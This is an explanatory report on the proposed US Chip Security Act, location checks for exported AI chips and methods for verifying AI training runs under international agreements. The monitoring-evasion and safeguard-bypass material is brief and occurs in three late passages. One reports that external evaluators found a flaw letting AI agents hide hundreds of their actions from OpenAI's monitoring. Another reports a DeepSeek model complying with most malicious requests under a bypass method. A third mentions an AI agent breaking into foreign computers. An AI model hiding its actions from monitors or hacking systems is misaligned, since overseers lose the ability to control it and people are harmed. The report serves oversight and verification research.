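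### What the bill would require

Huizenga's June amendment contains a detailed recent text of the bill, though the final version may differ. It covers chips under entry 3A090 of the control list, computers under entry 4A090 and some related products, but only if the maker designed or marketed them for data centres. It excludes gaming chips, ordinary central processors, network switches and any chips in the United States.

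The main duty would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It therefore would not seem to cover chips already installed abroad until someone transfers them. The Commerce Department could still check those chips' location and ownership under a separate power in the bill.

Each chip would need a "chip security mechanism" for reliably verifying whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under an arms embargo or another country that the Commerce Department names. The department could choose from several mechanisms and set different ones for different regions or companies.

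| Mechanism | Who provides the evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic on-site audits or inventories | An inspector at the approved site | The owner may have time to prepare |
| Periodic attestations that all chips are accounted for | An American company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable | Commerce relies on the company's own account |
| Signals between the chip and a trusted server | The chip and the server's operator | A chip may be silent for innocent reasons |

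Commerce could also approve an alternative that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip. Attestations require a company to keep continuous control of the chips and oversee their repair and disposal, so they would suit an American cloud company that runs its own data centre in Malaysia. A distributor that sells servers and never sees them again could not meet those requirements.

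Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The June text is less demanding because Commerce could accept an inspection or an attestation instead of a signal from the chip.

The deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law. The dates below assume the end of December 2026.

| Step | Time allowed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on possible mechanisms | 210 days | Late July 2027 |
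| Commerce proposes regulations | 270 days | Late September 2027 |
| The requirement and final rule take effect | One year | End of December 2027 |
| Commerce completes its first assessment of stronger mechanisms | Two years | End of December 2028 |
| Commerce may require stronger mechanisms | Two years after the assessment | End of December 2030 |

These dates are deadlines, so Commerce could move faster. Rehman (2026), a blogger who says she has no legal experience, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that they are far too late, and notes that the 2025 bill allowed only 180 days for the main requirement. She wants the public to press Commerce to act well before the deadlines.

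A later change to the reporting duty has received less attention. In the March 2026 committee text that Rehman quotes, the final rule "includes" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, but in Huizenga's June text the rule "may include" that duty. If the final bill keeps the June wording, Commerce could require the checks without requiring companies to report failures.

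The reporting duty would be valuable because, unlike most current duties, it would not depend on what the seller knows about a violation. A company would have to report any evidence of tampering, as well as any chip that stopped responding and was not repaired within a reasonable time.

Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, but would not have to. Rehman wants this to be compulsory, partly because the records could later help verify a treaty. The records would give inspectors a starting list of chips and buildings, though the list would leave out Chinese chips and smuggled chips that nobody had registered.

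The bill would also let Commerce waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and if the department's other powers could not deal with competition from foreign chips that lacked such checks. Commerce would have to send Congress a quantitative justification at least 30 days before any waiver.

### Measuring distance by delay

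A server can put an upper limit on a chip's distance by timing how quickly the chip replies. The check works as follows:

1. The server sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge, and starts its clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds, and returns the signature.
3. The server stops its clock and checks the signature against its record of the chip.

The chip cannot prepare its answer before it receives the random number. Its owner also cannot alter the measurement by changing the chip's clock, because the measurement uses only the server's clock.

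Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond (ms). The message has to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 150 km of distance:

greatest possible distance in km = 150 × round-trip time in ms

Singapore and Hong Kong are about 2,600 km apart. Even at the speed of light, a message from Singapore would take about 17.3 ms to reach a chip in Hong Kong and return. If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply in under 17 ms, the chip is not in Hong Kong.

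| Reply to a server in Singapore | Greatest possible distance | What the reply proves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 300 km | The chip is in or near Singapore, but could be in southern Malaysia or Indonesia |
| 13 ms | 1,950 km | The chip is not in Hong Kong or on the Chinese island of Hainan |
| 17 ms | 2,550 km | The chip is not in Hong Kong, but could be on Hainan |
| 40 ms | 6,000 km | Very little, since almost all of China is within range |

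Hainan, China's southernmost province, is only about 2,000 km from Singapore, so the limit that rules out Hong Kong does not rule out all of China.

The limits are cautious because real messages are slower. Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which raises the minimum for Hong Kong to about 26 ms even if the cable runs straight. The chip also takes time to sign its reply. A server could allow for these delays and set a more generous limit, but that limit would depend on assumptions about the network that a faster radio or satellite link could make false.

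A slow reply is poor evidence of diversion. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 30 ms, the chip may be in Hong Kong, or it may be across town behind a congested network. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result. A single 5 ms reply is enough to put the chip within 750 km of the server, however slow the other replies were.

### Keys, servers and connections

The method depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. If a smuggler could copy the key, a cheap device in Singapore could sign challenges meant for a chip in Hong Kong. Without a copy, the smuggler would have to forward each challenge to Hong Kong, and the signature would arrive back too late.

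This partly answers critics cited in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, who expect owners to fool location checks with virtual private networks (VPNs), proxies or artificial delays. A VPN can give a computer a false internet address, but it cannot make a distant chip reply sooner. Artificial delays are a greater problem if a server uses several reply times to work out a chip's exact position, since the owner can distort all of them. Delays can also make a diverted chip look like an approved one with a bad connection, if inspectors get used to accepting slow replies.

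The servers have to be close to the chips they check. A server in Singapore is well placed to check chips in southern Malaysia, but not in northern Vietnam. Even from a server in Hanoi, the check would be difficult because the city is within about 150 km of the Chinese border. The chip's reply would have to arrive in less than about a millisecond to rule out China, and the chip might need longer than that just to sign it.

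CSIS estimates that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 trusted servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $25,000 per server, and that the necessary firmware update would cost under $1 million. These sums would be small for Nvidia even if they were ten times higher, but they exclude the cost of staff to investigate failed checks and manage compliance.

The connection may be harder to guarantee than the servers. A chip can reply only if it has power and can reach the server. For security reasons, many data centres are behind firewalls or have no outside connection. Large cloud companies also keep some chips switched off. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report for the research institute IAPS, Avellar (2026) adds that the method reveals little while chips are being shipped or stored.

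Those are also times when chips are easy to divert. The boxed equipment at Megaspeed's data centre in 2024 would not have replied to a delay check, but officials could have set a deadline for the chips to start replying.

### Whether chipmakers can do it

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade group, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says the company's representatives were much more confident in technical discussions with him. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review.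 Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection alone is weak evidence, but Nvidia's later actions support it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software to combat diversion.

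The program that the customer installs on each server sends readings about the chips to a cloud service run by Nvidia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Nvidia uses these readings and communication delays to assess whether the chips are where they should be. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the program works with Hopper and newer chips, but that only Blackwell and Rubin chips can use it to prove their identity cryptographically. If the software cannot establish that a particular Hopper chip, such as an H100, sent a reply, a fast reply is much weaker evidence of where that chip is.

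TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. It is now hard to call the basic technology untested. But the total is smaller than the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported, and most customers so far have had no reason to deceive the software. Nvidia has not published a timetable, an enforcement procedure or penalties for customers that refuse. Its requirement may also miss a front company that buys from a server maker and claims the machines are for its own use.

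Some other objections apply more to the original bill than to the latest text. CSIS warned that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years, longer than the six months first proposed. The June text allows a year and does not direct Commerce to require a location check that needs new hardware. These changes make the bill more practical, but a software check is generally easier to tamper with than one built into the chip.

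### The fear of hidden access

Foreign customers may worry that an American chip that can report its location could also spy on them or shut down on command. Chinese officials had similar suspicions about Nvidia's H20. According to CSIS, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 and cited claims by American experts that such chips could be tracked or disabled remotely.

CSIS compares the bill with the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an encryption device backed by the US National Security Agency that would have given the government access to users' keys. Foreign firms responded by advertising alternatives without that access. CSIS expects European and Israeli chipmakers to have a similar opportunity now. They seem a distant threat to Nvidia because they have nothing comparable to sell, but the same argument is useful to Huawei in countries that already distrust Washington.

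The June text includes an assurance to buyers that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a "kill switch", a block on use outside a permitted area, or anything that meaningfully weakens a chip's security. But it does not ban such features, and a suspicious buyer might notice that Commerce could perhaps impose them under another law. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips and check those licences before a chip could connect.

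Without a kill switch, a smuggler can disconnect a diverted chip from the server and keep using it. The chip's failure to reply would still give BIS a reason to investigate the last known owner.

### Inspections with time to prepare

For data centres that cannot connect to an outside server, an inspection may be the only practical check. The bill calls for "periodic" audits or inventories, and Rehman objects that this wording would allow an owner to prepare. If the owner knows the date, it can bring back chips it has lent out or hide evidence that it has moved them. Rehman wants random or very short-notice inspections, like those used in nuclear verification.

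American prosecutors allege that defendants in one smuggling case set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another, according to *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner editorial supporting the bill. An inspector who counted boxes and read labels might have found nothing wrong.

Rehman accepts that "periodic" need not mean regular, so Commerce could write surprise inspections into its rule. Avellar's proposal would also reduce the problem by using delay checks first, then sending an inspector or ordering a video tour when something looks wrong. An owner could not easily predict those visits, although it would know that its chips had missed a check. Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to stage, and Avellar warns that an owner could use AI to fake the footage.

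More frequent inspections require more inspectors. The administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, but Avellar doubts this would be enough and suggests that accredited private auditors could do some of the work. Nvidia has also promised to do its own physical checks after delivery.

Inspectors making surprise visits also need permission to enter. In the 1990s, China decided whether and when American officials could see exported computers. If a buyer turned inspectors away now, the Commerce Department's main leverage would be to block further sales to that buyer.

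### A chip in its approved building

Suppose a company in southern Malaysia owns 2,048 H100s and connects all of them to a server in Singapore. Every chip replies within 2 ms, every serial number matches the seller's records, and an unannounced inspector finds nothing missing. A Chinese developer could still rent the whole cluster, train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in about two months, and download the weights without any of the chips failing a check.

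Such a rental would probably need a licence under the November 2026 rule, but the location checks would not show who was renting the chips. CSIS makes the same point with the example of a chip in Singapore that "might serve a U.S. university or a Chinese military contractor".

Location checks are little better at policing licensed sales to China. If a Chinese company buys H200s lawfully, BIS should expect the chips to reply from the company's city. The delay in the reply would not show whether the company had passed the chips to a military laboratory a few kilometres away. An inventory might show that, but it would not show whether the company was using the chips it still had for military work.

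The June text partly distinguishes between moving a chip and using it. Commerce must study how to verify whether someone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, but the compulsory mechanisms need only address diversion. Later assessments must consider how to prevent unauthorised use, and Commerce could then require new mechanisms, which might include on-chip devices that record or limit workloads. Under the bill's timetable, Commerce might not impose that requirement until the end of 2030.

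## What verifying a training run would take

A location check can show that a chip is in its approved building. To verify a training run, inspectors would also need a precise claim to test and evidence of what the chip computed there.

Verification might mean checking a claim that no training run in a country exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, or that a particular cluster only served finished models. Inspectors could test the claim about the cluster by monitoring machines they already know about. To test the claim about the country, they would also have to account for any undeclared chips.

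*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a method called compute accounting. A data centre's operator keeps a record of what its chips did, and inspectors check that record. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

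Suppose an operator has 100,000 H100s, and inspectors confirm what the chips were doing for 90% of a 90-day period. The unconfirmed time is equivalent to 10,000 H100s running for 90 days, which could deliver at most 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 16 bits or 1.5 × 10²⁶ at 8 bits. To rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at either precision, inspectors would have to account for about 94% of the chips' time. They would also have to add up the unconfirmed time across periods, since an operator could spread a run over several.

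### Shavit's proposal

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model, proposed a scheme that many later designs draw on. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a portion of the weights, whose values change with every training step. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's built-in software copies that portion to the developer's storage at random moments. It also computes a hash, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the underlying data, and saves it for inspectors. The moments have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in other weights just before each copy.

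The developer also keeps a transcript of the run, consisting of the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. If an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the developer must produce a transcript that accounts for it. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so inspectors recompute only parts of it. They can use a genuine transcript to work out the total compute, what data the developer used and how well the model performs on agreed tests. Shavit thought it plausible that inspectors could detect false transcripts reliably, but listed this among the unsolved problems.

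Inspectors choose chips at random and either visit them or have their servers sent to a neutral site. They check each chip's serial number and saved hashes and look for signs of tampering. An owner with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its electronic protections, but usually only by damaging it in ways an inspector could see.

Random checks work well because inspectors need to find only one incriminating chip. If 1% of chips carry evidence of a breach, each check has a 99% chance of missing it, and 300 checks have this chance of finding at least one:

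1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Inspectors would need to check almost the same number of chips whether the total were 30,000 or 10 million. That number depends much more on the share of chips with evidence. If the share were 0.1%, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 chips.

Shavit's own formula also allows for chips that took part in a run but happened not to save any weights. When inspectors check once per training period, it reduces to:

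chips to check = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − share × q)

Here p is the desired chance of detection, "share" is the fraction of chips used in the run, and q is the chance that a chip used in the run saved its weights at least once. Training Google's PaLM took about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would occupy roughly 990 H100s for 30 days at full speed, or about 1% of the chips of an owner with 100,000. If each chip saves its weights every ten days on average, q is 95%, and inspectors need about 245 checks a month for a 90% chance of detection. For a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 60 checks a year would be enough, because the owner would have to use about half its chips.

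These figures apply to runs that reach twice the legal limit. Weights saved before a run crosses the limit are not incriminating, so inspectors need enough time after that point to find incriminating ones.

Shavit also estimated the staff needed to detect a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Detection would take about 232,000 checks a year, or 232 inspectors if each could do 1,000 a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. The estimate covers only chip inspections, not the people and computers needed to recompute transcripts.

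The scheme has gaps that more inspectors would not close. Many chips sold before any agreement lack the necessary security features. Owners also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way for a chip to detect whether it was training a model. He would therefore exempt some chips at first, and his guarantee would not cover them. A government could also get a chipmaker to sign software that secretly skipped making the copies.

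### Six kinds of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes six "layers" of verification, so that a government that defeats one would still have to defeat five others. The paper draws on interviews with 18 experts but has not been through formal peer review.

| Layer | What it observes | What stays secret | How an operator could deceive it | Readiness |
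|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Which code and data the chip used | Inspectors see a confirmation, not the code or weights | A hidden flaw in the chip, or tampering | Some features are on sale but may not resist a state |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The data can stay with the owner | Hidden messages or an unmonitored connection | Mostly designs |
| Sensors and recomputation | Power use, and samples of declared work | A jointly secured computer handles the private data | Disguised work, or a sensor set up wrongly | Tests on single chips |
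| Whistleblowers | What staff know | Reports can be limited to violations | A small, loyal team | Could start soon |
| Interviews | What staff know | Questions can be limited to violations | Lies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Sites, purchases and communications | Very little, since it needs no consent | Concealment | In use, but of unclear effectiveness |

Baker and colleagues think any one of these layers could verify compliance by itself if fully developed. They also expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until substantial further research is done. The layers may be less independent in practice than in theory, because a government that controls a data centre can both tamper with its sensors and threaten its staff.

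### Secure chips and neutral data centres

Some AI chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which runs code in a protected area and produces a signed statement of what ran there. Baker and colleagues think such features could be the most precise way to verify a claim. Two parties could agree on a program, run it on private inputs from both, and learn only the result. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that the protection would hold up against every state.

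*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says this method still needs research and development before regulators could rely on it for AI chips. It adds that current versions do not work across several chips, which would exclude large training runs, but that claim comes from an older source and may be out of date.

Both parties would also have to trust the chip's maker. China has voiced suspicions about the H20, and the United States would have similar doubts about a statement signed by a Huawei chip. Instead, they could put a separate secure processor beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tries to open it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared work. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Both sides would still need to examine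 the processor's design and supply chain.

A developer will not hand its weights and data to a rival government, so the parties would need to agree on where to do the recomputation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing facilities "a tall order".

Even an honest run may not repeat exactly, because chips can round numbers slightly differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which is about customers checking AI companies rather than governments checking each other, therefore accepts small differences. A looser tolerance would fail fewer honest developers but give dishonest ones more room to alter the calculation. The paper divides training into blocks that a customer can check separately, inside secure hardware, from the model's state at the start and end of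 each block. Baker and colleagues also want better tests for code and data designed to pass partial recomputation.

### Network traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway that would record everything entering or leaving a data centre. The gateway would send inspectors only hashes of the data, and the owner would store the data itself. Inspectors would later pick hashes at random, and the owner would have to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check that the declared work had produced it. If 0.1% of records were falsely reported, 3,200 such challenges would have a 96% chance of detecting it, by the same arithmetic as for chips.

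Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Splitters in the optical fibre let the owner see every signal sent to the inspectors, so it can confirm that they receive only the hashes.

An owner could hide messages in the timing of data packets or in unused parts of their headers, so the gateway would rewrite both. The gateway wouldn't stop a secret training run inside the building, but it would make sending the trained weights out unnoticed difficult. Guards would still have to prevent people from carrying the weights out on a disk. Cankaya and colleagues had not built the gateway when they described it, but they expected a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The owner would also have to store a very large amount of data for as long as inspectors might ask for it.

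An easier method is to make training impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links within each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links would be enough to send out text from a finished model, but too slow for the far larger amounts of data that chips exchange when they train a large model together. Inspectors would need to examine and guard the cables, but not see any code. But developers would have a strong reason to find training methods that need less communication, as DeepSeek did when it had to work with the H800's slower link.

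### Power use

When a chip trains a model, it repeatedly processes some data, works out how the weights should change, and then updates them. Inference involves only the first of these steps. The update depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, so the chip briefly uses less power, which an outside sensor can detect.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for previously unseen models.

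The researchers then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. They tested each disguise against software that had learned from the other three. The software detected training at least 99% of the time for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88% of the time for the hardest one, depending on the model. Adding a rule that detected the drop in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69%, so an operator using them would need more chips or more time.

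A chip's own reports of its power use are cheaper to collect than measurements from an outside probe. Gargiulo and Kulp describe a study by Rahman and Tajdari that used such reports to identify disguised workloads with 98% average accuracy, although it detected only 43% of the hardest kind. However, the operator controls the software that produces the reports and could replay old ones. An outside probe avoids this problem, but somebody has to install it and protect it from tampering.

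Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained software to recognize only permitted work and flag anything else, so inspectors did not have to anticipate every disguise. In 23.4 hours of recordings from an H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. In a continuous test, it also detected all 188 periods of training he hid among inference, typically within three seconds.

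The method failed when Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows of recorded permitted work that set the alarm threshold. The software then completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign of a problem. It still detected undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it only with that would have thought it was working. Inspectors would therefore have to make sure that an operator did no training while they recorded its normal work.

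Kimpson used a small model with 168 million parameters and did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise in response to the alarms. His software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, a rate that would produce about 3,700 an hour on a cluster of 32,500 chips. That rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. Inspectors could also ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off thousands at once.

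Power sensors may also reveal more than inspectors need to know. Other researchers have used similar signals to recover a model's design and weights. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their method worked almost as well after they reduced the recording rate 256-fold, so inspectors might protect this information by using sensors that record less often.

### Staff and informers

People who work on a secret training run may report it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's draft treaty, points out that a data centre involves many people besides AI researchers, including operators, hardware suppliers and the technicians who install its cooling. Interviewers could compare their accounts, and governments could encourage them to report hidden chips as a patriotic or humanitarian duty.

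Interviews and whistleblowers need no new technology and can reveal intentions, which a power sensor cannot. Interviewers also don't need access to the model's weights. But a technician who installs cooling may know that a building contains AI chips without knowing what they train. MIRI expects whistleblowers to come forward because states would adopt such a treaty only if many people feared AI. Much of the public may fear AI, but a government planning to cheat would choose loyal staff and could threaten their families.

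### Chips that nobody has declared

Every sensor and gateway described so far has to be attached to a known machine, so inspectors could verify all the declared chips in a country perfectly and still miss a training run in a building they didn't know about.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think this part of verification is the most likely to fail as forbidden runs get smaller. They use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of them to an owner, but it had located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think more research could identify many of the remaining owners, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

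Owners of smuggled chips would be reluctant to declare them, since doing so would mean admitting how they got them. The United States might have to promise, as part of an agreement, not to use the declarations to punish anyone.

Inspectors can look for large data centres from above. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for such a small building. In one test, software examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their detection limit rests on this one study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

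The table compares what inspectors might notice with what a hidden site could train. It assumes 16-bit training at 40% utilisation for the 10²⁶ run and uses DeepSeek's reported chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3.

| Hidden H100s | What is visible if nobody disguises the site | Time for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to repeat DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very large power supply and cooling plant | About a month | About a day |
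| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers | Over nine months | 12 days |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Eight years | Four months |
| 100 | A container with ordinary air conditioning | 80 years | Three years |

A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would be much easier to enforce than one near the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. But a government can disguise a site, and Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

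Electricity records could help if the host country shared them, but they would produce many false leads. Factories and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power around the clock, and between 10,000 and 30,000 known data centres draw more than 0.1 megawatts.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100s on the seabed. Power cables could supply the 150 to 200 megawatts needed and seawater could remove the heat, which satellites would be unlikely to detect except in shallow, calm water. Repairs would be much harder. When Meta trained a version of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. An underwater cluster would need a lot of spare equipment, and observers might notice its construction because only 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power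 cables. The paper concludes that a cheating state would more probably use an underground site or a disguised building on land.

Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the factory rather than search for the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible for new chips because TSMC dominates advanced packaging and only three companies make high-bandwidth memory. That is less true in China, where SMIC makes Huawei's processors, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too. Tracking new chips also would not locate the millions that manufacturers have already sold.

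### Many small sites

A developer can split a training run across several data centres. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each have as much computing power as one with 100,000, although they would lose time exchanging data over long distances. Scher and Thiergart expect a state that wanted to hide a run to distribute it this way, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. American officials had a similar problem in the 1990s, when buyers could combine computers each below the export limit.

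A lower limit on training compute would require inspectors to watch more sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of groups of chips as small as 16 H100s. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could reach the banned level in about a month. Other proposals would set the limit at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP, which would require much less monitoring but allow more powerful models.

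### Training, inference and danger

Even perfect sensors might not be enough to verify the claim that a cluster "only served finished models", because developers also use inference to produce training data. A gateway like the one Cankaya and colleagues designed could help, because inspectors could ask for samples of the outgoing data and check whether it went to customers or to another cluster for training. The rule would also have to specify which uses of inference count as training. MIRI's draft has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model, but inspectors would have to establish where one stage ended and the next began.

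A training run's total FLOP is also only a rough measure of danger, since algorithms improve and some small models can do serious harm. Baker and colleagues accept that inspectors might verify a compute limit perfectly without reducing the risk that led governments to agree on it.

Shavit's transcripts could support rules about more than compute, since inspectors could look for forbidden data or run agreed tests on the finished model. Scher and Thiergart describe how secure hardware might confirm that the tested model is the one the developer trained or released, but they consider the tests immature. A developer might pass every test because the examiners did not know what to look for. Once a model exists, its owner can also copy the weights to machines that no inspector monitors.

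### What existed by December 2026

Scher and Thiergart found in 2024 that the great majority of these methods still needed years of development, although they thought physical access to data centres could often make up for missing technology.

AI developers, whose work inspectors would check, had begun to ask for better tools. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they wanted the US government's help in preparing to slow AI development if that became necessary. The letter asked Washington to back joint work with other countries on technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI systems that automate AI research. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief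 executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

In September OpenAI and Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which called for evaluators to be financially independent and to have full control over what they write.

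OpenAI had already tried a limited version. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes how two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some staff, and found a flaw that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a summary and let the company remove sensitive details. OpenAI later said it had fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not confirmed this.

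On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups. Zvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working at OpenAI for four months. METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The groups can see some of what one of Shavit's transcripts would contain, including training data and intermediate versions of models, but they get this access through contracts instead of secure hardware.

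OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access". According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. The evaluators' task is to assess the safety of models and safeguards, not to account for every chip. It would also do little to reassure the Chinese government if OpenAI chose the evaluators and set the terms of their access.

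No international scheme for verifying training runs was known to be operating. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 24 November, American and Chinese researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint study of how the two countries might cooperate on verification.

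The governments' own plans were more modest. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the United States and China to discuss how to warn each other about dangerous incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own AI companies report such incidents.

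## Choosing between denying chips and monitoring their use

Inspectors cannot yet reliably check a training run in another country. Until they can, a government that controls the supply of chips can refuse to sell them, sell them and trust the buyer's promises about their use, or sell them with whatever monitoring is available. The argument over these options is largely about what a lead over China is for and how long control over chips can secure it.

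### Denial as a way to buy time

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is a prominent advocate of denial. In January 2026 he compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). He has also long warned about the dangers of an AI race, but told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that the two views "aren't really opposed".

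Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that if Chinese developers are level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments may avoid safety rules for fear of falling behind. A developer with a year's lead could stop to fix a problem and still be ahead when it resumed. Anthropic thinks tighter chip controls and action against distillation might give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also expects safety talks with China to go best while the United States is far ahead.

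A lead also determines who gets a dangerous capability first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

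Anthropic adds that Chinese developers are less careful. By its count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to want American developers to be first, but they are not evidence that withholding chips makes Chinese models safer.

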